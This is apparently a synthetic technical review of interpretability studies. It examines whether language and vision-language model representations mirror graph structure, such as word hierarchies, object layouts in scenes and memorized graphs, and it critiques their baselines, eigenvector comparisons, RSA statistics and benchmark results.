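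Nava and Wyart repeated the test with a power-law kernel, and the overlap again exceeded its baselines. With trees of only seven words, 144 roots qualify, and the alignment area is above the within-tree baseline for most but not all of them. They also tested activations from the middle layers of Gemma and Llama-3.2-1B, prompting each model with a single capitalized word. The overlap was much weaker but still above the baselines. The evidence is therefore stronger for the output vectors than for the activations with which the model processes text.

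### What each baseline excludes

The three baselines differ in how much they leave intact:

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a higher score excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace (k/15) | The number of words and of eigenvectors | Overlap due only to having few dimensions |
| Global label shuffle | The tree and the vocabulary's full set of vectors | Overlap that any words from this vocabulary would have |
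| Within-tree shuffle | The tree, its fifteen vectors and all similarities among them | Overlap due to which vectors are in the tree, wherever they sit |

The within-tree shuffle matters most because of the top eigenvector. Nava and Wyart subtract the mean of Gemma's whole vocabulary but not the mean of each tree, so fifteen words for organisms can still share a component that shuffling them cannot remove. In the fitted kernel, 87% of the top eigenvector's squared length lies along the constant vector.

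The effect on the baseline is large at small k. The table below, calculated from the fitted kernel, shows the average overlap with the prediction after a within-tree shuffle for vectors that match the kernel perfectly. The last column shows the overlap for the same vectors without the shuffle, when noise makes their directions random wherever eigenvalues are equal.

| k | Random subspace | Perfect vectors, shuffled within the tree | Perfect vectors, correct places |
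|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

An overlap of 0.7 at k = 1 would be ten times the random level, but it would not be evidence that the words are in the right places. Over all k, the shuffled vectors would have an average alignment area of about 1.5, compared with 0 for random subspaces. Subtracting each tree's own mean from its vectors and centering the kernel in the same way would remove the problem, because the average overlap after a shuffle would then be k/14 for any vectors.

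Nava and Wyart plot the overlap for labels shuffled within each tree, and the measured overlap is higher. They shuffled each tree's labels once, which is enough to compare thousands of trees with their shuffled versions but not to calculate a p-value for any single tree.

The within-tree shuffle moves words between levels as well as between branches. General words such as "organism" may differ from specific ones such as "fish" in frequency or usage, so vectors that reflected only this difference could beat the shuffle without representing the branches. A stricter test would move words only within their own level. There are 15,120 different ways to do this, and for perfect vectors it would raise the baseline at k = 2 from 0.43 to 0.56. It would also isolate the most important claim for a hierarchy, that each word belongs to the correct branch.

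### Where to cut the list of eigenvectors

The dips in the last column of the table come from ties. For a fifteen-word tree, the fitted kernel has these eigenvalues:

| Position | Eigenvalue | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.89 | Depth, all positive |
| 2 | 3.36 | Split at the root |
| 3–4 | 2.71 | Splits at the root's two children |
| 5 | 2.20 | Depth, general against specific words |
| 6–9 | 1.80 | Splits between the four pairs of bottom words |
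| 10–15 | 1.66 to 1.00 | Remaining patterns, with a tie at 12–13 |

If the vectors fit perfectly, the predicted and measured subspaces at k = 3 both contain the first two eigenvectors, and each contains one arbitrary direction from the tied pair. If the angle between these two directions is θ, the overlap is (2 + cos²θ)/3, which can be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. At k = 7, the overlap could be as low as 0.71. The score would dip and recover as k increases even though the representation had not changed.

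Comparing subspaces therefore solves the problem of ties only if k does not split a group of tied eigenvalues. The safe values of k here are 1, 2, 4, 5, 9, 10, 11, 13, 14 and 15, although the overlap at k = 15 is always 1. The alignment area includes every k, so perfect vectors would have an average area of about 6.4 instead of 7. This lowers the measured scores slightly and does not threaten the main result, but a researcher who reported only k = 3 or k = 7 could badly underestimate the fit.

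The overlap also tests for different things at different safe values of k. At k = 1 it mainly tests for a shared component, k = 2 adds the broadest division, and k = 4 adds the next two. By k = 9, the overlap expected by chance is already 0.60. The tied eigenvalues at positions 6–9 are also only 8% away from the one at position 10, so noise can mix eigenvectors across the cut even when k is chosen correctly.

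### A kernel in place of the Laplacian

Although the overlap formula is the same as in earlier sections, the reference matrix is not the Laplacian of the tree. Nagar (2017), in *Eigenvalue monotonicity of q-Laplacians of trees along a poset*, gives an identity, due to Bapat, Lal and Pati, that makes the difference exact. With q = e^(−1.235) ≈ 0.29, the inverse of the exponential kernel on a tree is proportional to

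I + q²(D − I) − qA

where I is the identity matrix. The largest eigenvectors of the kernel are the lowest eigenvectors of this matrix. It equals the Laplacian D − A only when q = 1, which would mean that co-occurrence did not fall with distance at all.

For q between 0 and 1, the two matrices have the same eigenvectors only if every node has the same number of neighbors. No tree with three or more nodes meets this condition, because its leaves have one neighbor each and at least one other node has more. On a ring, such as the months of the year, any kernel that depends only on distance has the same wave-shaped eigenvectors as the Laplacian.

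The tree's symmetry still makes the two sets of eigenvectors similar. Erzan and Tuncer (2018), in *Explicit construction of the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian*, find that the low Laplacian eigenvectors of regular trees are the constant vector, then the split at the root, then the splits below it. *On the spectrum of random walks on complete finite d-ary trees* (2019) finds the same two families, depth patterns and splits, for the matrix that describes a random walk on the tree. Because several matrices have this coarse-to-fine sequence of splits, observing it does not show which matrix produced it.

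On the fifteen-word tree, the Laplacian's lowest nonzero eigenvalues are 0.097 for the root split, 0.268 for the two splits below it, and 1 for the four bottom splits. A depth pattern also has eigenvalue 1, so positions 5 to 9 are a five-way tie. A cut at k = 5 is therefore arbitrary for the Laplacian, but it is safe for the kernel, which separates the depth pattern from the bottom splits.

The values inside each split differ too. In the root split, the Laplacian's values grow steadily toward the bottom of the tree, while the kernel's are largest two levels below the root and smallest at the bottom. The overlap between the two references is 0.87 at k = 1, 0.88 at k = 2, 0.92 at k = 4 and 0.97 at k = 9. Vectors that matched one reference perfectly would therefore score about a tenth lower against the other at small k.

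The differences disappear if the graph contains only the bottom words, with edges weighted by their similarities. *Spectral Top-Down Recovery of Latent Tree Models* (2021) proves that the splits of a symmetric binary tree are then eigenvectors of both the similarity matrix and the graph's Laplacian. Every bottom word has the same total similarity to the others, so the Laplacian is a constant multiple of the identity minus the similarity matrix. It therefore has the same eigenvectors, with the order of their eigenvalues reversed.

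The same vectors would do much worse on Dirichlet energy. If they matched the kernel perfectly, their energy over the tree's 14 edges, divided by the total spread, would be 1.51. The chance level is 2 and the minimum is 0.097, so they would be only 26% of the way from chance to the best possible score, despite a perfect overlap at every safe k. The kernel falls so quickly that even a word and its parent are fairly far apart, and the overlap does not reflect this.

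### The functional account

Nava and Wyart are replying to *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* by Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Park and colleagues who ran the random-walk experiments. That paper starts from the idea that adding a concept's vector, such as the one for "animal", to a model's final activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between "dog" and "parrot".

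This requirement determines part of the geometry. The model's log-odds between two next words are the dot product of its final activation with the difference between their unembeddings, so adding a vector v to the activation changes the log-odds by the dot product of v with that difference. If adding the animal vector must leave the odds between any two animals unchanged, every animal word's unembedding must have the same dot product with the animal vector. The difference between the bird and mammal vectors and the difference between the mammal and animal vectors are therefore both perpendicular to the animal vector.

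Park, Choe and colleagues estimated vectors for 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from Gemma's whitened unembeddings. They found that the cosine between a parent's vector and the child vector minus the parent vector is close to zero. Adding the plant-to-animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, while the average change for reptiles over mammals was −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2. These changes are dot products of the estimated vector with fixed unembeddings, so they are the same in every context. They express the same geometry in the model's output units and are not independent evidence that the model uses it.

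The cosine between the parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference also depends on how the vectors are estimated. If word vectors are random and each concept's vector is the average of its words, the cosine is zero simply because the child's words are a subset of the parent's, which makes the expected dot product of the two averages equal to the parent's squared length. Park, Choe and colleagues saw this in their shuffled baseline, so they estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words. The shuffled cosine then fell to around −0.2, while the real one stayed near zero. For random vectors and a parent with twice as many words as the child, simple averages of these samples would give −0.24.

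Their other baseline, a randomly chosen parent, is easier to beat. If two unrelated vectors have equal length, their difference has a cosine of −0.71 with the vector that was subtracted, so this baseline is guaranteed to be far from zero.

Nava and Wyart applied the same 70% procedure to vectors built from the fitted kernel alone. These also gave cosines near zero, though more widely scattered than Gemma's. The kernel does not require steering to leave narrower categories unchanged, so near-zero cosines alone are not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

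*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection to the functional account. It reports similar right angles between "joy" and "sadness", among categories made of unrelated objects, and in an untrained unembedding matrix. It attributes them to whitening and to the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma's vectors, since random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. This cannot explain the overlap results, because random vectors would score no higher in their correct places than after a within-tree shuffle. The overlap is therefore better evidence of a hierarchy in the vectors than the right angles are.

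### How far word statistics explain the geometry

Nava and Wyart's kernel vectors support their conclusion that hierarchical geometry need not reflect a hierarchy-specific mechanism. Their further claim, that usefulness does not drive the geometry, is harder to support. Co-occurrence can produce such a geometry without being its cause in Gemma, and they acknowledge that their theory does not yet cover transformer training. Researchers could test the claim directly by training models on text in which the co-occurrence tree differs from the "is-a" tree and checking which tree the vectors match.

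*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) relates the vectors learned by next-token prediction to a table of which words follow which contexts. It finds that patterns with larger singular values appear earlier in training, so broad categories emerge before narrow ones. *Beyond Co-occurence* studies a controlled setting in which no two inputs share a next token, and finds that representations still cluster by shared attributes early in training. Shared next tokens are therefore not the only possible source of such structure.

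Statistics of the training text also cannot explain a hierarchy that exists only in the prompt. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) described invented family trees to Llama models, reusing the same names in different relations each time. They trained a linear map to recover the distances between relatives from the activations. In the middle layers, the rank correlation with the true distances reached about 0.8 across five kinds of structure, compared with almost 0 for an untrained model. A trained map can pick out a part of the activations that contains little of their variance, so this result is not comparable with an overlap of leading eigenvectors. Relatives also still occur together in the prompt, because each sentence names two directly related people. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured the activations for the names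 in a list added at the end, which rules out closeness in the text as an explanation. However, attention could still have copied information between names that shared a sentence.

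## Three-dimensional scenes: similarity matrices and energy as a training target

The concept graphs so far came from designed walks, the calendar or a dictionary, but for objects in a room, the reference can be their physical positions. In May 2026, Wang and Gao tested whether vision-language models, which take in images or video as well as text, arrange their activations for objects to match the objects' layout in space. They then added Dirichlet energy to the training loss to see whether a closer match would improve the models' answers to spatial questions.

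### From a video to one vector per object

Wang and Gao used two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and 1,000 computer-generated scenes. Each scene has colored cubes, spheres and cylinders placed randomly on a flat floor, and a moving camera records it in 16 frames. The main text gives 6 to 12 objects per scene, while the appendix gives 3 to 8.

The models divide each frame into patches and compute an activation for each patch. Because the scenes are synthetic, the researchers know which pixels show which object. For each object, they average the activations of the patches it covers, giving more weight to patches it fills more completely, and then average over the video.

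The graph has an edge between every pair of objects, with a weight that falls with distance:

W_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2τ²)

Here x_i is the position of object i, and τ is half the median distance between the objects in that scene. The weight is 0.61 at half the median distance, 0.14 at the median and 0.0003 at twice the median, so distant pairs hardly affect the energy.

Wang and Gao prove that the low eigenvectors approach smooth functions of position as the number of objects grows and τ shrinks to zero. But they set τ to half the median distance, which does not shrink when more objects enter the same room, so the theorem does not cover the graphs they use. They also show that in a cube, the three lowest nonconstant eigenvectors each follow one axis. But every object in their scenes rests on the floor, so the scenes are nearly flat. In the same limit, the two lowest nonconstant eigenvectors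 of a flat square room each follow one axis, and the third is the product of the first two.

Dividing the energy by its average over 1,000 shuffles of the objects gives Geary's c with weighted edges, so its chance level is 1 in every scene. The ratio is lowest in the middle layers.

### RSA step by step

Neuroscientists developed representational similarity analysis to compare brain recordings and computer models, which have no units in common. *Representational similarity analysis (2008)* proposed comparing the distances between items in each, without matching a point in a brain scan to a particular neuron or model unit. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential early use that compared human brain scans with recordings from single neurons in monkeys.

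For each scene, Wang and Gao calculate the score as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the activations of every pair of objects.
2. Compute the weight W_ij for the same pairs from their true positions.
3. List each pair once, which gives 15 pairs for six objects.
4. Replace the values in each list with their ranks and correlate the ranks. This is the Spearman correlation.

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend comparing ranks because there is usually no reason to expect a linear relationship between the two sets of distances. Using ranks also means that changing τ doesn't affect the RSA score, although it does change the energy. The weight always falls with distance, so ranking the weights is the same as ranking the distances in reverse, whatever the value of τ.

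At layer 17 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the score was 0.01, about the chance level of 0. Wang and Gao suspected that color and shape were hiding the layout. They averaged the activations for each of the 24 combinations of color and shape over many scenes. Since the positions are random, such an average mainly reflects what the object looks like. They then removed the main directions along which these averages lie:

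| Directions removed | RSA | Accuracy of predicting color (chance 0.125) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| 11 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 23 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

The removal uses only color and shape, so it could not have created a match with the positions. The score of 0.61 is therefore good evidence that the activations contain information about the layout. But the position directions account for only 0.085% of the activations' squared length, compared with 11.86% for color. For InternVL3-8B, the paper describes a similar imbalance at layer 18 but gives no RSA values.

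It is less clear that the layout is a map of the room. Objects that are close together on the floor usually appear close together in the frames, and neighboring patches may have similar activations just because they are close together in the image. An RSA score against image distances would show how much of the 0.61 this could explain, but Wang and Gao do not report one. Nili and colleagues call explaining some of the variance in a representation "a very low bar" for a model, because many models will do so, and they recommend comparing several.

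### Three other tests of position

Wang and Gao also tried to predict each coordinate as a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Before they removed color and shape, this worked worse than a constant guess for one horizontal coordinate but explained 28% of the variance in height. They suggest that the model picks up depth cues. But the height coordinate of an object on the floor equals its radius, so the prediction may only reflect size.

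To test the model's answers, they recolored the objects without moving them and asked the same questions again. For questions about which of two objects is closer to a third, 41.0% of the answers changed, nearly as many as when the objects traded places (48.6%). They conclude that the model relies on color, because they expect answers based on position to stay the same. However, the questions identify objects by color and shape. After the recoloring, "the magenta cube" may be a different cube in a different place, or may not exist, so even a model that represented every object's position correctly would change many of its answers.

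They also added a vector to an object's activations at layer 12 and found that a linear prediction of the object's horizontal position shifted in the intended direction in 54 of 60 trials, compared with 29 for a control vector. But they built the first vector to change this prediction and the control vector to leave it unchanged. They did not check whether the model's answers changed, so the test does not show that the model uses the layout.

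### Steps or straight lines

RSA needs a reference distance, and different references can give identical scores. On a ring of sixteen nodes, one could count the steps between two nodes or measure the straight line between them in the spectral layout. For a circle of radius 1, d steps correspond to a straight-line distance of 2 sin(πd/16):

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
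| Straight line | 0.39 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.41 | 1.66 | 1.85 | 1.96 | 2.00 |

The second row rises whenever the first does, so both references rank the 120 pairs in the same order, with the same ties. For any set of activations, both references give the same Spearman correlation, so RSA cannot show which distance the model encodes. A Pearson correlation can distinguish them in principle, but the two references correlate at 0.975, so a little noise would hide the difference.

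The result depends on the graph. In the spectral layout of the four-node path from cold to hot, the two end nodes are closer together than nodes two steps apart. For this graph, the two references have a Spearman correlation of only 0.76, so RSA could distinguish them.

A similar test is possible for rooms. In the limit that Wang and Gao study, the spectral layout replaces a position x between 0 and 1 with cos(πx), which shrinks distances near the walls. Moving from the wall to a quarter of the way across changes the value by 0.29, while moving the same distance from there to the middle changes it by 0.71. Activations that follow the low eigenvectors should show this distortion, whereas a model that encodes ordinary coordinates would keep the two moves equal. The rank-based score is poorly suited to detecting the difference because it keeps only the order of the distances.

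### Why the distances are not independent

The 120 distances between sixteen activations are not independent, because each activation affects fifteen of them. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* that two squared distances that share an activation have a correlation of 0.25 when the activations contain only independent noise. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* gives this dependence as the reason for testing RSA scores by shuffling labels.

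As an extreme example, suppose the reference is a line of sixteen nodes, and fifteen of the activations are equally far from each other. The first node's activation is farther from all the others. The activations contain no information about the order of the nodes, but their distances have a Pearson correlation of 0.24 with the steps along the line, because the first node is also far from most others on the line. Shuffling the 120 distances separately gives a p-value of about 0.005, which is too small. Shuffling the sixteen nodes puts the unusual activation at one end of the line in two of every sixteen cases, so the correct p-value is 0.125.

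The error can be in either direction. With independent noise in all the activations, the variances derived by Diedrichsen and colleagues imply that chance correlations with the number of steps between nodes on a line of sixteen vary about 22% more than a formula for independent distances predicts. On a ring of sixteen, they vary about 27% less than predicted because no node is more remote than the others. Shuffling the nodes accounts for both effects.

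The toolbox that Nili and colleagues describe requires at least twenty items for a node-shuffle test. A scene with three objects has only six possible orders, so even a perfect match has a p-value of 1/6. With many scenes, one can shuffle the objects separately within each scene and compare the average score with the averages after shuffling. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* also distinguishes results that should hold for new measurements of the same items from those that should hold for new items. Resampling whole scenes would test whether the result extends to new rooms of the same kind.

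A shuffle does not protect against noise that nearby items share. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated four items with no true differences, but with a correlation of 0.15 between the noise in neighboring items. RSA gave a higher score to the reference that grouped neighbors in about 77% of runs, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased method. They suggest estimating the difference between two items in separate recordings and multiplying the estimates, so that noise from one recording is never multiplied by itself. Wang and Gao could do this because they filmed each scene along four independent camera paths. It would remove noise specific to one video, but not the tendency of nearby objects to appear close together in all of them.

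### Adding the energy to the loss

In the second part of the study, Wang and Gao fine-tuned both models on questions about the synthetic scenes. Some asked whether one object was to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another, and others asked which of two objects was closer to a third. The loss was

language loss + weight × penalty

where the penalty is the all-pairs energy score with weighted edges:

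penalty = Σ over pairs of W_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖² / Σ over pairs of ‖h_i − h_j‖²

The energy was calculated after removing color and shape, then averaged over five middle layers. Training lasted 500 steps of four examples each and changed only small matrices added to the attention operations of the middle layers.

The main text defines the penalty as raw energy, which the model could reduce by shrinking all the activations. According to the appendix, every reported run instead used the ratio, which stays the same when all the activations shrink together. The language loss also helps keep the activations from collapsing to one point.

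The ratio still rewards a partial collapse. For example, if four objects sit at the corners of a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, the median distance between them equals the long side, and the weights are 0.61 for the short sides, 0.14 for the long sides and 0.08 for the diagonals.

| Arrangement of the activations | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The true rectangle, objects shuffled (average) | 0.275 |
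| The true rectangle | 0.156 |
| The two objects at each end merged into one point | 0.109 |

The accurate map has a higher penalty than one that puts the objects at each end in the same place, because the ratio is an average eigenvalue, apart from a constant factor. It is lowest when all the variation follows the nonconstant eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, which usually puts the objects on a line. Wang and Gao justify the penalty with a theorem that avoids this by requiring several patterns to have a minimum size, but the training loss has no such requirement. Only the language loss discourages the model from discarding the other directions.

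### Accuracy on real scenes

Wang and Gao tested the fine-tuned models on two benchmarks that were not part of the training. VSI-Bench, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, introduced, has over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor spaces. Its eight tasks include estimating distances, judging directions and recalling the order in which objects appeared. People average 79% on a sample of its questions. MindCube tests whether a model can work out a scene from a few partial views. The results are averages over four training runs, in percent:

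| Training | Qwen, VSI-Bench | Qwen, MindCube | InternVL, VSI-Bench | InternVL, MindCube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 29.3 | 41.3 | 36.7 | 45.2 |
| Penalty based on distances in the image | 28.7 | 39.8 | 36.5 | 44.7 |
| Writing out the coordinates as text | 28.8 | 38.5 | 36.0 | 43.1 |
| Penalty based on distances in the room | 35.6 | 48.3 | 42.4 | 51.7 |

The penalty based on room distances raised accuracy by about six or seven points in every column. Questions about relative direction improved the most. On the easiest of these questions, Qwen gained 12.1 points and InternVL 10.9.

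The table omits the original models. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports VSI-Bench scores of 32.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 42.1 for InternVL3-8B, with a guessing baseline of 34.0. Fine-tuning on questions alone therefore seems to have made both models worse, and much of the penalty's benefit may come from avoiding that damage. Wang and Gao's overall scores also count the direction task three times, once for each difficulty level. Counting it once gives about 33 for Qwen and 41 for InternVL with the penalty, almost the same as the original models. This comparison is approximate because the two evaluations may differ in other ways, such as the number of frames.

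The penalty has a clearer advantage on MindCube. Cai and colleagues report 36.0 for the original Qwen and 41.5 for InternVL on a smaller version of the benchmark, well below the 48.3 and 51.7 with the penalty.

Some of the printed results are doubtful. InternVL scores 89.1% on estimating absolute distances, which would mean that its estimates are typically within about 10% of the truth, while Qwen scores 28.9%. Without this task, and with direction counted once, InternVL still gains about four points on VSI-Bench. On the hardest direction questions, Qwen's printed accuracies rise by 12.7 points, but the table lists a gain of 6.8.

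### When the score becomes the target

After a model has been trained to lower the energy, a low energy in the penalized layers mainly shows that the training worked. On new scenes, it could still show that the model had learned to infer positions from video, since the model does not receive the coordinates. But it would no longer be evidence that models develop a layout matching the scene on their own, and it would not show that they use that layout. Justifying the penalty therefore requires testing accuracy on tasks outside the training and comparing the results with those from penalties that use the wrong graph.

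The benchmarks are demanding in one respect, because the models were trained on simple synthetic shapes and had to answer questions about real rooms. However, accuracy also rose by more than four points on questions about the order in which objects appeared, which does not depend on the room's layout. A general effect, such as less damage from fine-tuning, could explain this gain better than an improved map. Wang and Gao report no energy or RSA scores for the fine-tuned models, so it is unknown whether the models with better layouts were also more accurate.

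The penalty based on image distances is the study's only wrong-graph control. It is useful because it applies the same kind of pressure to the activations and uses a graph that the model can infer from the video. If any smoothness penalty protected the models from damage, this one should have helped too. It slightly lowered accuracy instead, which favors the explanation that distances in the room matter.

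The strength of this evidence depends on the penalty's weight, which Wang and Gao varied for the room-distance version. The table gives the change in VSI-Bench accuracy, in points, compared with training on questions only:

| Weight | Change for Qwen | Change for InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| 1 | +3.0 | +5.7 |
| 3 | +6.3 | +0.5 |
| 9 | −0.7 | −0.9 |

Even the correct graph adds only 0.2 points for Qwen at a weight of 0.3. The paper does not give the weight for the image-distance penalty or results for it at different weights, so that penalty may have failed because its weight was unsuitable. According to the appendix, the main Qwen results use a weight of 0.3, chosen for its validation accuracy, but the reported accuracy of 35.6%, a gain of 6.3 points, matches a weight of 3. If the researchers picked 3 because it did best on VSI-Bench, the benchmark was not fully independent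 of the training choices.

The paper proves that a small penalty reduces spatial errors, but only under the assumption that changing the model to lower the energy also lowers those errors. The experiment was supposed to test that assumption.

Wang and Gao did not try a penalty with shuffled coordinates, which would keep each scene's edge weights but assign them to the wrong objects. Since the model could not infer the shuffled graph from the video, any gain would have to come from penalizing the activations and not from the layout. Running the shuffled and image-distance penalties at every penalty weight in the table would allow a fair comparison with the room-distance graph.

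## Graphs memorized in a model's weights: when a spectral cause can be shown

The cause of a geometry is easier to study in a small model trained only to recall a graph's edges. The researcher chooses the graph, the loss contains no energy penalty, and the researcher can inspect every training step. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained such models and traced the resulting geometry to the graph's low eigenvectors. Their argument is most complete for a two-layer model.

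### Two ways to store an edge

Suppose a model must learn that node v can follow node u. It could give each node an arbitrary vector Φ and store the edges in a separate matrix W, which works like a lookup table. The model's score for v following u is then Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v). Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this associative memory. The node vectors are nearly orthogonal and contain no information about the graph.

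The model could instead score two nodes by the inner product Φ(u)·Φ(v), so the vectors themselves have to encode the edges. In geometric memory, as the paper defines it, this score also reflects how many steps apart the nodes are, even if they never appeared together in training.

For sparse graphs such as rings, a lookup table and a geometry need similar numbers of bits. The lookup table is also easier to learn. With frozen node vectors, a wide network learned the edges of several small graphs in two steps of gradient descent. When the vectors could change, a geometry took 100 to 200 steps to form. The two tests used different learning rates, and no geometry formed at the rate that suited the lookup table. Still, neither compactness nor speed explains why the geometry appears.

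### Paths the model never saw

The main experiment uses a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead from one root. The model memorizes every edge in both directions. It also learns to name the path from the root to a given end node, or leaf, for 75% of the leaves. In the test, the model must name the first step toward one of the remaining leaves.

If the model stored the graph as a lookup table, it would have to trace the path back from the leaf one edge at a time without outputting the intermediate steps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that this is very hard to learn when the only feedback is whether the final answer was right. If all the nodes on a path have similar vectors, the model only has to pick the neighbor of the root whose vector best matches the leaf's.

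A transformer and Mamba (a sequence model without attention) chose the first step with up to 100% accuracy on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Guessing among 10,000 paths would be right 0.01% of the time. With its node vectors frozen, the transformer failed even after 50,000 passes through the data. This suggests that the model needs the geometry, although freezing the vectors also removes trainable parameters.

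The geometry also appeared in models trained only on edges, so it does not depend on training on paths. Further training on paths briefly brought these models to high accuracy on unseen leaves, after which performance usually deteriorated.

### Following a two-layer model step by step

To study the cause, Noroozizadeh and colleagues reduced the model to a simple version of node2vec, a method that represents the nodes of a graph as vectors. Each node has one vector, used both when the node is the input and when it is a possible answer. The vectors are the rows of a matrix V, and the entries of VVᵀ are the scores for each pair of input and answer. Softmax turns each row of scores into probabilities, which form the matrix P. The correct probabilities are the entries of D⁻¹A, which gives each neighbor of the input node equal probability.

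A training step with learning rate η changes V by ηCV, where

C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ

C is therefore the gap between the correct and predicted probabilities, added to its own transpose. The rest of the argument mixes derivation with observation:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Each training step changes V by ηCV | Derived from the loss |
| C starts close to the negative of a normalized Laplacian | Derived for long, nearly orthogonal starting vectors |
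| VVᵀ and C keep the Laplacian's eigenvectors during training | Observed; no proof covers the softmax |
| C's nonconstant eigenvalues start negative and rise to zero, smoothest patterns first | Argued informally for nearly equal degrees; order observed |
| V keeps only the smoothest patterns | Follows from the steps above; observed on small graphs |
| The same bias shapes transformers | Conjectured |

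In the experiments, the vectors had 100 coordinates, far more than the graphs had nodes. On a ring and a grid, the trained vectors still used only two dimensions, which matched the low eigenvectors. On graphs with unequal degrees, long training can make all the vectors alike, so the researcher may have to stop early to see the layout.

### The ring of sixteen, worked out

The observed step can be proved on a ring if the starting vectors are orthogonal and of equal length. Each row of VVᵀ is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the softmax preserves this pattern. The eigenvectors are therefore waves throughout training, as in the co-occurrence theory for months.

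The wave with k cycles initially grows at rate 2 − 2q − λ_k, where λ_k is its Laplacian eigenvalue and q is the probability the untrained model gives to the current node minus the probability it gives to any other node. The value of q is close to 1 for long starting vectors and close to 0 for short ones.

| Cycles k | Laplacian eigenvalue | Initial rate, long vectors | Initial rate, short vectors | Rate at the final circle |
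|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 1.85 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.59 | −0.59 | 1.41 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 1.23 | −1.23 | 0.77 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0 | −0.59 |
| 8 | 4.00 | −4.00 | −2.00 | −2.04 |

Training removes the sharpest waves first when the vectors are long, much as repeated averaging does within a prompt, while the slowest waves grow fastest when the vectors are short. The paper's derivation covers long vectors, but the rates decrease linearly with λ_k in both cases.

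To test this, a researcher can measure the size of each wave at every early training step and plot its growth rate against λ_k, which is not possible for a finished language model. Few of the many processes that produce the same final circle would also produce this line. In a related check on the two-layer model, Noroozizadeh and colleagues tracked each eigenvector's share of V during training. The smooth patterns settled at a stable size while the others shrank toward zero.

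The end point of training on the ring can also be calculated. The loss is a convex function of VVᵀ, and because the vectors have so many dimensions, the only constraint on this matrix is that it has no negative eigenvalues. At a circle whose vectors have a squared length of about 6.85, the k = 1 waves have a rate of zero and all the sharper waves have negative rates. Since the loss is convex, this means no other arrangement has a lower loss. The solution is unique, except that all nodes may also share an extra vector at right angles to the circle.

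The circle gives each neighbor a probability of 24% and the current node 40%. The best purely local storage available to this model, with equal scores for all nonadjacent nodes, gives each neighbor only 11%. The two-layer model learns the circle rather than local storage because the circle fits the edges better.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe the bias toward few dimensions as arising without the usual pressures, such as narrow vectors or weight decay, which shrinks weights during training. But using the same vector for a node's input and output also restricts the model. If each node had a separate output vector, the scores could take any values, and the loss would keep falling as the scores grew without limit. The calculation therefore does not apply to models with separate output vectors or extra layers.

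### Why the geometry of transformers is weaker

In the paper's plots of small graphs, the two-layer model's layouts are much more orderly than those of transformers. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers have the same spectral bias but also store some edges as a lookup table, something the two-layer model can hardly do. They acknowledge that they cannot yet tell the two kinds of storage apart in a deep network.

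In experiments on a ring of fifteen nodes, the balance between a geometry and a lookup table depended on how the network was trained. The network had three layers, no attention, and 512-dimensional vectors. With small starting vectors and a low learning rate, a weak geometry formed. When the starting vectors were fifty times larger and everything else was unchanged, the vectors stayed nearly orthogonal, as in a lookup table. With these larger starting vectors, a geometry formed if the learning rate was higher or weight decay was strong.

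Extra layers also allow negative eigenvalues, which the two-layer model cannot represent. The vectors can then zigzag, so that neighbors are far apart and nodes two steps away are close together. These patterns help the model avoid predicting that a node follows itself. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues added an edge from every node to itself, the zigzags mostly disappeared. Zigzag layouts have high Dirichlet energy, so high energy does not show that a model is using a lookup table.

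### Pairs that never co-occurred

Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that their plots can show that a geometry exists but not how global it is. For the deeper models, they used UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional vectors in two or three dimensions, which can make a local structure look global. Their example of such a structure is a path whose nodes have the vectors (1, 1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 1, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, 1, …) and so on. Each vector overlaps with its neighbors' vectors and is orthogonal to all the others.

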